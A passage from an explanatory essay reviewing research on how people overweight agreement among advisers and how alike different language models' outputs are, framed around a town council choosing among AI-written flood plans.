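Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap between messages, to 1, for treating the messages as independent. In the main experiment, the median was 0.68 among the 47 people with overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 without. The median for overlapping messages was still 0.65 when the stakes were tripled, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. About one in six corrected almost perfectly, and most of the others corrected very little.

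The mistake is avoidable. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was zero. The published version, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), reports that most participants could do the arithmetic but approached the problem wrongly, and that drawing their attention to the overlap had large effects. A council could get similar help from a note on what its planners have in common. But it can't subtract the overlap, because nobody can tell it how much of each plan comes from a shared source.

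An approver can make the same error with her own opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats her own information and an AI system's advice as independent when they overlap. She overestimates the value of the advice and also counts the shared information twice. A councillor who read about floods online before the meeting, and then found that the planners agreed with her, could make this mistake even with only one plan to consider.

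People do no better with articles than with numbers. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments with 240 participants each. In the first, people read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that it would keep improving. A baseline group read one article on each side. Two other groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one group and the same expert in the other. Agreement was 15 points above the baseline with four experts and 13 points above it with one expert cited four times. Participants could pick out the experts' names afterwards, so they had noticed the sources.

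Readers might reasonably assume that four journalists who chose the same expert had all checked the expert's credentials. To weaken that explanation, Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students who had to cite a source for an essay on Swedish tax policy, and gave every essay on the favourable side the same six facts. The gap between true and false consensus was then one point. In another experiment, they first asked participants which kind of consensus was more believable, and half chose the kind with separate sources. Among those people, separate sources later raised confidence by 20 points and a single repeated source by 14. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about forty people in each group, the test could have missed a tendency to give the repeated source somewhat less weight.

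One experiment, in which articles reported that students had seen a bear on a school campus, came out differently. Several separate witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but several articles citing one witness raised it by only 4. People do discount repetition when the claim depends on who saw what. Whether a town should build a wall is much more like a forecast for Japan's economy than a bear sighting, so the council is probably in the situation where people discount repetition least.

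People also differ in how much they care whether a consensus is independent. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims from mock social media posts. Nearly all moved towards the consensus, and most responded the same way whether or not the people posting had used the same sources, but some gave an independent consensus more weight. A council of a dozen members may well include someone who asks where the planners got their ideas.

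### Several AI advisers that agree

There is little direct evidence about AI advisers. Experiments on how several agreeing AI agents influence people date back to at least 2025, with more in 2026, but none of those described below had people choose among whole plans written by rival language models.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the fourth premise. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model gave three verdicts on each car, one based on the photographs, one on the specifications and one on both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed, which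 meant that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

Participants still responded to agreement between the partial verdicts. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the share of wrong advice they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them had almost no effect, and people overruled about 46% of the wrong advice either way. The figures for wrong advice are rough, because they rest on eight cars with agreement and eight without. Seeing the agreement also made participants' decisions slightly more accurate overall, because the model was right more often than they were. Mishra and colleagues note that two calls to one model can share its assumptions and errors, but their design can't show that participants mistook the calls for independent judges.

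*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could each consult two AI systems. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI systems 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Even then, teams usually kept the correct answer, but they already knew it, unlike a council that has never thought of a buyout.

How the advisers present themselves also matters. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions with three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. The effect was weaker and less consistent on questions of value. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected a coordinated campaign, and held their original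 view more firmly. The researchers assigned each agent its position, so the experiment shows how people respond to the number of agents on one side, but not whether they take the agents' common origin into account. Lee and Lee suggest that interfaces should show when agents share tools, memory or sources.

The largest of these experiments used simpler advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from panels of one, three or five decision trees, which are small programs that make a prediction by working through yes-or-no questions. Each tree was right 70% of the time, and a language model put the trees' reasons into words. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. The table shows what they did when the majority of a three-member panel contradicted their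 first answer.

| Prediction | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a correct answer against a 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people far more likely to keep a correct answer. If planners behave like these trees, one buyout plan among four could help the council even if the council rejects it, by showing that the wall is open to question.

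Yet the panels also improved people's decisions. With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisers gave no further gain. Tsuchiya and Baba trained each tree on a different random sample of data and features, so the trees' errors were partly independent. When all five trees in a panel agreed, they were usually right, and so were the people who followed them.

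## The view that agreement among planners costs the approver little

If advisers who all agree are usually right, an approver may have little reason to want them to disagree. Suppose each town has one best flood plan, and each of four planners finds it 95% of the time, independently of the others. All four will then propose that plan in about 81% of towns, and whenever they differ, at least one of them has made a mistake. If a council required four different plans, at least three of them would be worse than the best one.

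The formula for the gain from choosing among plans also supports this view, because the gain is proportional to the spread in the plans' quality. When all the planners come close to the best plan, there is almost no spread, so the council loses little by taking whichever plan arrives first instead of choosing among them.

Some similarity among planners is desirable. Emily Wenger, a Duke University professor who studies the similarity of language models, said in *Are all LLMs the same?* (Kayser-Bril, 2025), an article for AlgorithmWatch, that people expect models to be alike in using language properly and sticking to facts. She added, "We want them to be original in ways that humans find helpful." Four planners should give the same figure for the river's highest recorded level and use the same method to calculate the pressure of water on a wall. A fifth planner that used a different method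 would add variety the council doesn't need.

Like similar AI systems, engineers who took the same courses and use the same design manual tend to propose similar plans, and towns have long relied on such engineers. According to Kayser-Bril, Wenger has found that people's responses are much more diverse than models' responses, but four engineers hired by a town aren't a representative sample of people.

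Kayser-Bril's own experiment shows a limit of this defence. He asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for 200 important dates in world history and collected about 300 lists, with more than 70,000 events. The lists were not very alike. Two from ChatGPT had on average 18 events in common out of 100, and one from ChatGPT and one from Google's Gemini had 14. Yet they shared large gaps. The fall of Rome in 476 came up hundreds of times, the fall of Angkor in 1431 never did, and contraception appeared three times. A list can have every date correct and still leave out most of the world. Likewise, planners can rightly agree on every fact about the river and still all leave out the buyout.

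### Convergence on the truth

Similarity between models would be more reassuring if they became alike by getting closer to the truth. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this happens. They compared models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each picture or piece of text. For a given item, they found the items that each of two models placed nearest to it and counted how many the models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did. Language models trained only on text also matched vision models more closely as they got better at predicting text.

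Huh and colleagues attribute this partly to competence. Each additional task a model must perform rules out some ways of representing the world, so a model that performs many tasks has few left. They conjecture that models are approaching one statistical model of the reality behind both images and text. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, and they compare it to convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is converging on the truth. If they are right, four planners with the same picture of the river agree because they have each learned about the same real river.

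Later work has weakened the evidence from these measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why bigger models would look more alike even if they had nothing in common. First, bigger models tend to represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises some similarity scores by chance. Second, they tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the best match will be higher for the bigger pair by chance alone.

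To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one model's picture of a dog might be paired with the other's caption for a bridge, and measured how high the scores still were. Once they allowed for chance, most of the convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. Models still agreed to a significant degree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. For planners, this is roughly like agreeing that a levee is similar to a dyke without sharing an overall picture of how the options relate.

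Others accept that the models' representations are alike but doubt that truth is the cause. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the step from aligned representations to an underlying truth unmotivated, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is still no consensus on what the representations are converging to. One obvious alternative is that planners trained on web text are converging on what people have written about floods. If most of that writing is about walls, the planners could converge on it very accurately and still be no better at predicting whether a wall would be right for this town.

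Plans also depend on what happens after someone acts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers had tested the hypothesis on still images and text but hardly at all on the effects of actions. Even a perfect model of the river wouldn't determine what the town's goal should be. Two people who agree on exactly how high and how often the water will rise can disagree about whether a family should have to leave its house. So the hypothesis, if true, is a reason to trust the planners' facts but a much weaker reason to trust their choice of plan.

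### Who gains when everyone uses the same ranking

The theory behind the sceptical view comes from hiring, where two firms that share a ranking can both end up worse off. But the people they hire may be better off. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and applicants. All firms want the most able applicants but see only noisy scores, and each applicant has a favourite firm.

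Suppose that 1,000 equally able people apply to two firms with 250 jobs each, and half of them prefer each firm. If the firms share one set of scores, both make offers to the same 500 people, who all go to the firm they prefer. If each firm scores the applicants separately, some people get an offer only from the firm they like less. About 293 then end up at their favourite firm and 207 at the other. The number of jobs is the same either way, so sharing scores doesn't increase the number of people rejected by both firms, but it does change who they are. With shared scores, an able applicant who gets one unlucky score has no second chance, which is why Peng and Garg find that some applicants do worse under monoculture although applicants on average do better.

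Firms do worse when they share a score. With separate scores, an applicant needs to impress only one firm, and a more able applicant is more likely to do so. As the number of firms grows, firms together hire almost exactly the most able applicants, even if each firm's scores are poor, as long as very large errors are rare enough. With a shared score, adding firms doesn't improve hiring. In simulations with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, firms hired more able people with separate scores, while applicants were happier on average with a shared score, however similar the applicants' preferences were.

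A council choosing a flood plan is like a firm choosing among applicants. It wants the best plan, but it makes no difference to a plan which town adopts it, so the benefit to applicants doesn't carry over. The firms' loss does, because when planners share a ranking, a buyout that one planner leaves out loses its extra chances of reaching the council through the others. The result is therefore a good answer to the claim that monoculture harms everybody, but it gives an approver little reassurance about agreement among planners.

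### What a menu is worth

The claim that the approver loses little when planners agree also depends on what makes a menu valuable. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) compares the main answers economists have given. These answers can be tried on two menus for the river town, one with the four walls and the other with the plain wall and a buyout.

Economists usually value a menu by its best item, so variety adds nothing once the best plan is on the menu. If the wall with pumps is best, the four walls make a better menu than the plain wall and the buyout, and leaving out the buyout loses nothing. This rule is the most favourable one for the view that agreement is harmless, but it doesn't guarantee that the best plan is on the menu. If the buyout is best, the four walls are worth less than a menu with only the buyout.

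The rule also takes for granted that the approver knows what it wants. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. For such a person, two menus combined can be strictly better than either one, which is impossible if a menu is worth only its best item according to fixed preferences. It makes sense for someone who doesn't yet know what she will prefer when the time comes. If pᵢ is the probability that she will turn out to have preferences i, and uᵢ(x) is the value of plan x under those preferences, one way to value a menu M is

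V(M) = Σᵢ pᵢ × (the largest uᵢ(x) among the plans x in M)

Suppose the council orders plans in spring and votes after an autumn election. The new council may care most about keeping the neighbourhood together or about ending the danger for good. The values below are invented.

| Plan | If the council wants to keep the neighbourhood | If it wants to end the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wall with pumps, the best of the four walls | 9 | 4 |
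| Plain wall | 8 | 3 |
| Buyout | 3 | 10 |

If the two outcomes are equally likely, the four walls are worth (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 and the mixed menu is worth (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The four walls are the better menu only if the chance that the council will want to keep the neighbourhood is above six in seven. So agreement among planners can leave an approver worse off even when they agree on the plan it would choose today.

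Few councils could write down such probabilities, or even list the ways they might change their minds. But an approver who expects surprises of some kind has a reason to keep options open without knowing what the surprise will be. Kreps later reinterpreted his analysis as a model of contingencies that nobody foresees, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended it in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. This reason doesn't apply to every extra plan, since a wall in a different shade of concrete adds nothing unless the council might one day care about the shade.

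### Counting options and weighing them

Other economists have asked how much freedom a menu gives, apart from how good its items are. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms:

1. Any two menus with one option each give equal freedom.
2. A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

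Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, and it ranks menus by their number of options. Any two single-option menus tie, and adding options to both sides keeps the tie, so all menus of the same size tie. The second axiom, extended in the same way, then puts every larger menu above every smaller one. The menu of four walls gives twice as much freedom under this rule as the menu of the plain wall and the buyout.

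The axioms give the wrong result for a choice of transport. The first axiom implies that a traveller who can go only by train is as free as one who can go only in a blue car. If both are also offered a red car, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free, though the first can now choose between a train and a car and the second can choose only a car's colour. The red car adds much more to the first traveller's options than to the second's. Foster objects to the part of the third axiom about removing options but regards the part about adding them as fundamental to freedom. The example is a problem even for the part about adding options, as long as single options are ranked as equally free.

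Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting a menu into groups of similar options and counting the smallest number of groups needed. The four walls would then count as one and the mixed menu as two. This fixes the car example, but it doesn't allow for degrees of similarity.

The multi-attribute theory in *A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) allows for degrees. Each feature that someone cares about has a weight, and the diversity of a set is the total weight of the features its members have, with each feature counted once. Their handbook chapter, *Diversity*, gives the example of whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. If being a mammal is the only shared feature that matters, whales and sharks together are worth the sum of their separate values, while whales and rhinoceroses are worth less than their sum, by the weight of "mammal". An item therefore adds the same or less diversity as the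 set it joins grows.

For the flood menu, suppose that holding the river back has weight 5, moving people out of its way also has weight 5, and each plan has a unique feature with weight 1. The menu of four walls scores 5 + 4 = 9, because the approach they share counts only once. The menu of a plain wall and a buyout scores 6 + 6 = 12. Adding a fifth wall to the first menu would raise its score by 1, while adding a buyout would raise it by 6. The table shows the rules together, and its numbers are comparable only within a row.

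| Rule | Four walls | Plain wall and buyout |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, if the council is sure it wants to keep the neighbourhood | 9 | 8 |
| Best plan, averaged over two equally likely preferences | 6.5 | 9 |
| Number of plans | 4 | 2 |
| Weighted features | 9 | 12 |

The weights are hard to obtain. With five plans, up to 31 different groups might share a feature. Scoring each pair of plans for dissimilarity would be easier, but Nehring and Puppe prove that pairwise scores are enough only when the features have an orderly structure, such as the branches of an evolutionary tree. They also reject the average dissimilarity between pairs as a measure of diversity, because it jumps when two nearly identical items become one. That is a reason for some caution about studies that summarize a set of AI answers by average pairwise similarity.

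Diversity also does not guarantee quality. A proposal to turn the whole town into a lake would score well on diversity because it shares few features with a wall. The two absurd alternatives that Kissinger's departments presented alongside their preferred option would also score well. An approver who wants a real choice needs plans that differ from one another and are good enough to adopt.

Most people seem to judge how much freedom a set of options gives by counting the options, but judge which set is better mainly by quality. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, had 4,902 people in ten countries compare 15 pairs of menus of hospitals on behalf of other people. A large majority ranked the menus' freedom as if by the number of options. Participants' judgements of which menu was better overall varied more and depended mainly on quality. Still, over 80% at least once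 preferred the menu with more freedom although its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. A council that judges the same way could see four plans as a generous choice even if all four propose a wall.

Valuing choice for its own sake also leads to puzzles. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five plausible conditions and shows that they can't all hold. A flood example gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose every sensible person prefers a buyout to either of two mediocre walls, but sensible people disagree about which wall is better. A menu of just the two walls offers a choice worth something, and adding the buyout surely can't reduce that value. But a menu of just the buyout offers no choice, and adding two walls that no sensible person would pick surely can't create one. The same menu of three plans would then both offer a valuable choice and offer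 no choice.

### Which disagreements evidence can settle

This dispute is partly about values. No experiment will show whether a town should care about options it will never take, or how heavily keeping a neighbourhood together should weigh against moving it. An AI system that scored menus for diversity would need someone to supply those weights, most naturally the approver. Kreps's reason for variety is partly factual, because a council can check how often earlier councils changed their minds between ordering a plan and voting on it.

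The main disagreement with the sceptics can arise even when both sides share the same values. Both can accept that a set of plans is only as valuable as the best one in it, and still disagree about how often the best plan is missing when the planners agree. That depends on whether the planners agree because the plan suits the river or because they tend to recommend it for any river, and on whether they make the same mistakes. One useful test is to give them a different river and see whether their advice changes to suit it. Their agreement deserves some trust if they recommend a wall where engineers favour a wall and a buyout where engineers favour a buyout, but not if they recommend walls for both rivers.

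## Whether different models give the same answers to open questions

Models may agree on a factual question because they are all right. That can't explain why they agree when a question has no right answer, such as a request for a metaphor, so researchers mostly use such questions to study how alike models are. A request for a flood plan falls in between, because some plans are better than others but the request leaves many choices to the planner.

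The best-known measurement is in *Artificial Hivemind*. The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests from 26,070 they had collected from real conversations with a chatbot. They put each of the 100 to more than 70 models, 50 times per model, and describe 25 of the models in detail. To compare two models, they averaged the embedding similarity between one model's answers and the other's to the same request. Across pairs of models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, averaged 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of a range of phone cases.

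The models also repeated themselves. When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

The only baseline in *Artificial Hivemind* is the similarity between answers to different requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In their September 2026 re-examination, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that almost any two answers to the same request would score higher than this. Such answers share a topic, a language, a rough length and usually a format, however different their ideas are. Answers to different requests, such as an advertisement for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air, can have no topic or vocabulary in common.

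Their harder baseline therefore compares answers to the same request that express different ideas. To measure it, they used answers from 43 models, supplied by the original team. For 50 requests, they had software group the answers by their embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. Because this method uses embeddings both to form the groups and to measure similarity, for 15 of the requests they also had a language model label the main idea of 100 answers from the text alone. The two methods gave similar results.

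| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different groups | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, whatever the ideas (*Artificial Hivemind*) | – | 81% | 61.2% |

A pair that scores above 0.8 may therefore consist of one metaphor about a river and another about a thief. But pairs in the original study score above 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so the request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

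That ratio is better evidence that one model repeats itself than that different models agree, because the 61.2% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, sampled with a method meant to increase variety. The averages for different models, 0.71 to 0.82, are the figures to compare with the new baseline. Answers with different ideas already score about as high as the bottom of that range, but clearly below the top. The comparison is rough, because it sets averages against medians from a partly different set of models and requests. It suggests that some pairs of models give answers hardly more alike than the request itself makes them, while other pairs give answers that are a good deal more alike.

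*Artificial Hivemind* also measures similarity between models by taking, for each request, the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave, and counting how many models wrote them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the count would be one if the models shared no ideas, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 writers with really different ideas.

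### One river and many rarer metaphors

The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. An earlier version of the paper describes two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the request to 15 newer models, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 604 (80.5%) used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. There were also many rarer comparisons, such as a candle, a glacier and a train. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river.

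An effective number turns such shares into a single figure: the number of equally common items that would be just as varied. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number of metaphors is 2 when two metaphors each appear half the time, but only 1.4 when one appears 90% of the time and the other 10%. The 617 answers with a single metaphor have an effective number of 1.86. So the description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers are, if anything, more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. The original team's data are more concentrated still. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of their models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

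The rarer metaphors matter more to someone who can ask many times than to someone who asks for four answers. If 85.1% of answers use a river metaphor, four answers drawn at random will all use one slightly more than half the time.

Time is also an unusually favourable example. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, including love, travel and the Internet, and time produced the least varied answers of the twelve on the original study's measure of how much a model repeats itself.

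Most importantly, *Artificial Hivemind* does not include human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and they might do so as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they did not use the submissions.

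The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more careful on several of these points. It describes the time metaphors as "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional picture, although the main text still refers to two primary visual clusters. It says that answers to different requests are "not a matched baseline". The earlier version called for solutions at the training level, which Schaeffer and colleagues disputed partly because rewording the prompt had increased the measured variety. The current version presents better training as one part of a remedy. It still claims that different models produce "strikingly similar outputs", and it still includes no human answers.

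### Models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three tests of creative thinking to 102 people and to seven models from seven companies. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to twenty words, where each word is the next one that comes to mind. The last asks for ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The table gives the average distance between two respondents' answers, measured as 1 minus their embedding similarity. A higher figure means more variety.

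| Test | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, so the lack of variety showed only when the answers were compared with each other. Part of the difference on the first test probably came from the way models phrase their answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only single-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halves the gap. The study also included only seven models, which make 21 pairs, and all seven are at least two generations old.

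*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* covers a wider range of requests, comparing 23 models, all with published weights, with volunteers who answered the same 390 requests in 13 languages. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the average pair of people. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often produced nonsense in languages other than English.

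Only about three people had answered each request, and the models wrote about four times as much as the people did. The researchers showed that length hardly affects how similar one model's answers are to each other, but they did not check this for answers from different models. The people's answers had an average similarity of 0.657, which is lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for models' answers with different ideas. The two studies used different requests, but the figures suggest that part of the gap comes from a way of writing that models share, which raises their scores even when their ideas differ.

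Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, avoided embeddings. They also avoided paid participants, whose instructions may make them more alike than people usually are. They used 120 web pages on which readers had highlighted sentences for their own purposes, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences on each page by importance. They then compared sets of sentences, each containing a fifth of the page. Most people and models pick sentences from similar places on a page, so Nakayashiki and Watanabe subtracted the overlap to be expected from position and length. If A and B are two sets of b sentences, and A′ and B′ are random sets with similar positions and lengths, then

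excess agreement = (|A ∩ B| − expected |A′ ∩ B′|) / b

A typical page had 70 sentences, and each reader's or model's set contained 14 of them. Two readers' sets had 4.1 sentences in common, 0.6 more than the sentences' position and length would predict. The sets from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 in common, 2.8 more than predicted. These two models are unusually alike, since the median excess across all 153 pairs of models was about 1.3 sentences, compared with 0.6 for readers. In 28 pairs, the models agreed less than two readers do, and the smallest models agreed with each other about as much as readers do.

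Even the median may overstate the difference. Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each model's top choices with a random selection from each reader's highlights, because readers don't rank what they mark. When they applied the same random selection to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the excess for that pair fell by 40%, from 0.203 to 0.122. If the median pair's excess fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.056, not far above the readers' 0.040.

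The models also had a common goal, which the readers lacked. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe changed GPT-5.4's goal to predicting what a reader would mark, its choices agreed with its earlier ones only 39% as much as usual. When they reworded the instruction but kept the goal the same, the figure was 91%. So some of the agreement between models may come from what they were asked to do, and a council could reduce that part by changing what it asks for. No model agreed with readers clearly more than readers agreed with one another, so the models didn't agree simply because they were better at seeing what readers care about.

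*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) provides the human metaphors that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks, though they are not about time. Dong and Yakura asked 644 people, half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for experiences such as a very boring class or a very messy room. Some wrote alone and others had help from AI. For every writer, they then had three models each play a person with the same age, education, native language and other traits. They measured how close each metaphor was to the average of the others in its pool, so a higher score means less variety. The score was about 0.41 for people who wrote alone and 0.56 for the most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached 75.3% of the people's diversity. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, even the one in which people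 had started from an AI system's ideas.

Raising the sampling temperature helped only up to a point. Only GPT-4o mini at temperature 2 went further, and about one word in seven of its output was gibberish. Dong and Yakura had planned the human experiment in advance but not the simulations. Each simulated pool also came from a single model, so the study can't show how varied a mixture of the three models would have been. It is better evidence about councils in which one system plays every role than about councils that use several systems.

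### One-word answers

Long answers differ in so many ways that any measure of their similarity is open to dispute. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided most of this problem by asking 105 models for one word at a time and counting exact matches. Each model answered 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. The models answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity" 46% of the time. Oak was just as common when Parikh let the models reply at any length, so the one-word limit did not cause the agreement, at least for trees.

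Psychologists have long recorded the first example that comes to people's minds in such categories. In the 20 categories that Parikh could compare, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. The fairest comparison gives each model one vote, like each person, and uses the 14 categories with full human data. The most common answer then got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

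The people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who had listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. A broader group of people would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap. But the models' answers were sometimes more varied. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

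The models agreed on second choices too. When they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time. They rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Of the students, 14% named orange as their first fruit, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 answers from models. If planners behaved the same way, a council that rejected the walls and asked for something else might get the same second idea from nearly all of them.

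### Asking again or asking another model

Different models therefore do give similar answers, but the degree of similarity depends heavily on what researchers count. It is very large when an answer is a single word and much smaller when an answer is a selection of sentences. Qiu and colleagues found a similar contrast within longer answers when they compared 18 models on 279 requests, measuring similarity both between whole answers and sentence by sentence. The sentence-by-sentence measure matched human judgements of meaning better, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42, and it showed less similarity between models. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between different models' whole answers fell by 10%, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. This trend may not hold for the strongest models, because the study mostly tested small ones and the model sizes changed from year to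 year. It does suggest that models' answers can become more alike in general theme while their details become less alike. A flood plan has a main idea, which resembles a one-word answer, and many details, so four planners might well all propose a wall but differ on nearly everything else.

The council could seek more variety by adding another planner or by asking the same one again. Several studies measured how much variety each option gives. The figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

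| Measure | One model, asked twice | Two models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of whole answers, 13 languages (*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*) | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Similarity of whole answers, English (Qiu and colleagues) | 0.899 | 0.824 | – |
| Similarity sentence by sentence (Qiu and colleagues) | 0.737 | 0.679 | – |
| Excess agreement on important sentences (Nakayashiki and Watanabe) | 0.272 | 0.203 | 0.040 |

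In every row, answers from two different models vary more than repeated answers from one model. In the study of 13 languages, the increase is just over half of what would be needed to match the variety between two people's answers. In the last row, which compares GPT-5.4 with itself and with Claude Opus 5, it is about 30%.

A new model can also have its own fixed preferences. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit all eight times, while most models said cheddar and apple. A typical model would seldom give either of Fable's answers, even if asked repeatedly.

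Using a different model doesn't guarantee different answers. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that GPT-4o's excess agreement with itself was only 0.101, so asking it twice gave more variety than asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 once each. Two of Google's Gemini models had an excess agreement of 0.289 with each other, about as high as GPT-5.4 had with itself. Using models from different companies doesn't always help either. When Wenger and Kenett compared five versions of Meta's Llama on the test of unusual uses, the average distance between them was 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 between models from different companies. The best choice of model may also depend on the request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that no one model gave the widest range of good answers to every question.

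Adding more models brings diminishing returns. *DivAlgo* (2026) examines computer programs, where researchers can count different methods of solving a problem as well as different wordings. With ordinary repeated requests, the most varied single model had an effective number of 4.32 methods. A mixture of programs from 24 models had 6.69, about one and a half times as many. The models tended to prefer methods that were popular with human programmers, which would explain why combining so many of them added so little.

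## Whether the likeness extends to advice, strategies and plans

The plans an approver reviews have to fit a situation, unlike a metaphor or the name of a tree, and some plans fit better than others. Researchers have compared several models on material closer to real decisions, including readings of clinical cases, research proposals, business strategies, public policies and moves in an international crisis.

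### Sixteen readings of one patient

Psychotherapists can often read one patient's troubles in several defensible ways, so a panel of models has room to disagree. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen invented cases to sixteen models from ten families. Each model took the part of an experienced supervisor, chose a school of therapy from a list of ten, and wrote 600 to 800 words in Spanish about the case. It did this thirty times per case, and 7,082 readings remained after the researchers discarded faulty outputs. Sets of readings of the same case, one from each model, had an average effective number of 1.69, compared with 1.43 for sixteen readings by a single model.

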